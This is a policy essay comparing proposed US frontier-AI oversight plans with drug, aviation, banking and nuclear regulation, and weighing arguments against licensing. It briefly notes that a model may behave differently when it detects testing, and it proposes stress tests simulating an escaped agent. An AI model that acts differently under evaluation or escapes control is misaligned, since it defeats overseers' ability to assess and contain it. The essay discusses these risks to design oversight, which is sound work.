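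The power to ground or recall a product is much weaker when the product can be copied. The FAA knew where every Boeing 737 MAX was, but nobody can track the copies of a model whose weights are public. A better comparison is with a chemical that doesn't break down. Manufacturers spread PFAS for decades, and nearly every American now has some in their blood. For both these chemicals and open-weight models, a check before release is far more useful than any power afterward, yet most of the plans concentrate on what the government can do once a model is out.

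A rule that applies only at release would miss the dangers of internal use, as drug law before 1962 missed the thalidomide samples. Drug law now requires a 30-day wait before the first human trial. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to send its early test results to the government before employees start using a much stronger model. After 30 days the developer could go ahead unless the agency had found a specific danger. The agency could still order a halt later, even if it had missed the deadline. This rule would slow developers less than requiring full approval would.

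The first trial of a drug is also small, which limits the harm if the drug is unsafe. AI developers do something similar when they offer a preview to selected partners. But because a single user of an AI model could start an epidemic, a small preview is safe only if the developer knows who the users are and watches what they do.

AI has nothing like aviation's accident statistics, and developers have no settled tests for some of the main risks. Randomized trials can fill part of the gap. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about making a biological weapon. OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and its GPT-4 model. The groups with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. Today's models are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence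 about them, but researchers can reuse the method. It works less well for loss of control, because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Stress tests may suit that risk better, since they examine what would happen if something went wrong, however unlikely. An agency could have testers act as an escaped agent and measure how long the developer took to notice. In July 2026 OpenAI took more than a week to notice. The agency would have to vary the scenarios and keep them secret, or developers would prepare only for the expected one. Silicon Valley Bank's example also suggests that some scenarios should contradict what most experts expect.

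### What each plan borrows

| Plan | Closest existing device | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | The 30-day wait before a drug's first human trial | Any duty to take part, or power to object |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The FDA's review before sale, with a deadline | The power to refuse approval |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Compulsory testing before sale, as for medicines | A stated level of safety that a model must reach |
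| Anthropic's plan | The FAA's power to ground aircraft | A certificate before the first flight |
| FRONTIER Act | Bank examinations, with an emergency power like grounding | A clear duty to fix what the examiner finds |
| Amodei's November outline | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants | Settled technical rules for the inspectors to enforce |

Anthropic's plan only partly resembles aviation regulation, although the Institute for Security and Technology calls it an "FAA-style testing regime". The FAA keeps an airliner out of service until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe. Under Anthropic's plan, a developer could release a model without anyone's permission, and an agency could act if it later found a violation. Anthropic goes further than the FAA in making evaluators independent. It suggests licensing outside evaluators and paying them through a common industry fund, while the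 FAA still relies on employees of the company it regulates. Anthropic also says government evaluators could eventually replace private ones.

OpenAI's plan resembles the drug system but lacks its most important feature, the regulator's power to keep a product off the market. An FDA that could only publish its opinion would have done little to stop a manufacturer as determined as thalidomide's. Under the plan, if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Congress abandoned the same rule for medicines in 1962 and for chemicals in 2016. The refund in the current chemicals law is a better approach because it gives a company some compensation for delay without letting an unreviewed product through.

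Unlike Boeing's delegated employees, to whom they are sometimes compared, the independent verification organizations (IVOs) in the FRONTIER Act would work outside the company, which should make them harder to pressure. Their conclusions would also be only advice, whereas a delegated Boeing employee could make a finding that legally counted as the FAA's. An IVO would be more like a bank examiner who visits twice a year and leaves a list of problems. If the Act creates no duty to correct those problems, a developer could accumulate unresolved warnings, as Silicon Valley Bank did, and the government could force a change only once a catastrophe was imminent. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed about two days after its emergency became visible.

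Congress could avoid this by giving every serious finding a deadline and consequences that escalate automatically. A developer that had not fixed a dangerous flaw after 30 days might have to stop giving new customers access, and after 60 days stop using the model internally for research. Supervisors would then have to justify leniency rather than find the courage to act. The agency could also borrow the FAA's alternating weeks by having its own staff do every other assessment of a developer and comparing their findings with the IVO's.

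Finance offers another possible model. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported that the government was considering a watchdog like FINRA to vet the top AI models. FINRA is a private body, funded by stockbrokers, that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a federal agency. It can hire quickly and can expel a firm from the industry. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single one dominates it, while an AI version might depend on only five, which could make it easier for one firm to dominate.

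### The case against licensing

A licensing system forbids a company to release a product until an official approves it. Critics who accept everything above about the dangers of AI can still think licensing would do more harm than good, because people also suffer when a useful product arrives late or never. Officials may face a congressional hearing for approving a dangerous drug but rarely for delaying a good one by two years, because patients who die waiting don't know the drug would have saved them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, with little improvement in how well they worked. Later researchers found that new drugs had also become scarcer in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of the fall.

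Nuclear power is an even more worrying precedent. The NRC approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, partly because changing safety requirements made plants slower and more expensive to build, though high interest rates, weak demand and cheap gas also contributed. Utilities burned coal instead. *Mortality Risk from United States Coal Electricity Generation* (Henneman et al., 2023) linked pollution from coal plants to 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020. Even a modest number of extra reactors would have saved many of those lives. In 2024, Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

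An AI licensing agency could make the same kind of mistake by holding back a model that would have helped hospitals find flaws in their software, while criminals used a slightly weaker foreign model to attack them. Speed matters more than in the older industries because a two-year delay makes an AI model obsolete but leaves a drug still useful. If reviews took as long as they did at the FDA in 1991, each model would come out nearly three years after its developer finished it.

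Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even OpenAI's milder audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, partly because of the cost of certification but more because of the cost of designing an aircraft.

Supporters of licensing can point to aviation, where the FAA certifies every design and flying is both cheap and very safe. But engineers and regulators learned what to test from decades of crashes, and an AI agency would start without comparable knowledge. If it can't say what evidence would earn a license, developers can't prepare, and officials will decide by instinct or in response to political pressure. This is the critics' most convincing point, and it is strongest for loss of control and automated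 research, where the tests are weakest. It applies less to biological weapons, where experts can at least check whether a model's instructions would work.

The critics' argument for waiting until harm occurs is weaker. Aviation regulators could learn from crashes because each one killed at most a few hundred people and then ended. The argument against licensing every model also doesn't rule out other controls before release. Under a rule like the one for first human trials, the developer could proceed after a short wait unless officials had a specific reason to stop it. This would delay most models by a few weeks at most, and the developer could use that time for tests it would have run anyway.
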